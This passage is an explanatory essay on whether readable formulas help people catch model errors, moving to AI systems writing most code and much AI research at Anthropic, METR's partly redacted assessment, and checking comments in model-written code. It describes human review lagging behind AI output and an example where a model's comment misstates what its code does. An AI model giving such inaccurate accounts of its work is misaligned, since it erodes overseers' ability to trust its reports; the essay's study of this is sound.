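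Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd apartment because the extra detail overloaded them. The results of the last two experiments fit this explanation. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions. A distilled formula with 60 nodes and a dozen constants is more like the eight-weight model than the two-weight one.

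These results don't transfer directly to engineers, who have more training than people paid $2.50 for an online task and more reason to study a formula. The weights were also much simpler than anything PySR returns. Still, the experiments are good evidence against assuming that people who can read a model will notice when it is wrong. They also suggest an easy precaution, writing down what an optimizer should do in a few cases before looking at its formula.

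Symbolic-regression researchers have mostly relied on expert opinion instead. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023) describes a 2022 competition with 11 entries, in which an expert in the field judged the interpretability of formulas for a real forecasting problem. Other criteria included accuracy outside the range of the data and rediscovery of known laws. According to *ERBench* (2026), a later benchmark called SRBench++ also has experts rate interpretability on field-specific tasks. Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of their own algorithms.

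Ratings like these measure how clear a formula seems to an expert, which may differ from how well the expert can use it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model, but they did not follow it more closely.

Zheng, Lu, Goldie and their colleagues, who distilled the optimizers and loss functions described above, did not test whether readers could use the formulas. Their work therefore gives no direct evidence that engineers who read a formula can predict its failures or improve it. A simple experiment would give some engineers DPO's formula and others the original network's heat map, and ask both groups to predict which of several new environments each algorithm would do badly on.

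### When machines write much of the code

The question matters more as AI systems do more of the design work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's language model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

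Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though they don't all agree. But human review has become a bottleneck because engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

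In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems. By Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. No area of the work was fully autonomous. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

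METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

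These figures don't show how much of the work involves new optimizers or loss functions, and much of it is probably ordinary software. But they suggest that if an AI system finds a better training method inside a company, people outside may never see it, however readable it is.

When a language model writes an optimizer as code, there is no teacher network to distill, so distillation is probably unnecessary for many designs. Goldie and colleagues found that asking a language model usually worked better when there was a good hand-made algorithm to start from. Distillation is still relevant when there is no such starting point, as with LPG, or when a trained network does something nobody has managed to write as a program, as with Disco57.

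Code from a language model often comes with comments, and these need checking too. Suppose that an optimizer contains the lines

```
# limit the update so that large gradients can't cause large steps
update = min(m, 0.1)
```

where m is a running average of the gradients. If m is 50, the update is 0.1, as the comment promises. If m is −50, the update is −50. A reader who trusts the comment will believe that the optimizer limits its steps, when it does so in only one direction. Something similar happened to Goldie and colleagues, whose language model explained each algorithm it proposed and still produced an optimizer that never changed a network's last layer.

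A distilled formula at least comes with a measured error, because the search compares it with the network on thousands of inputs. A comment has no such score unless someone writes a test for it. A second model can do some of the checking. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change for defects such as bugs and security flaws, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But checking an explanation of why a new optimizer works would, for now, still require training networks with and without the feature said to make it work.
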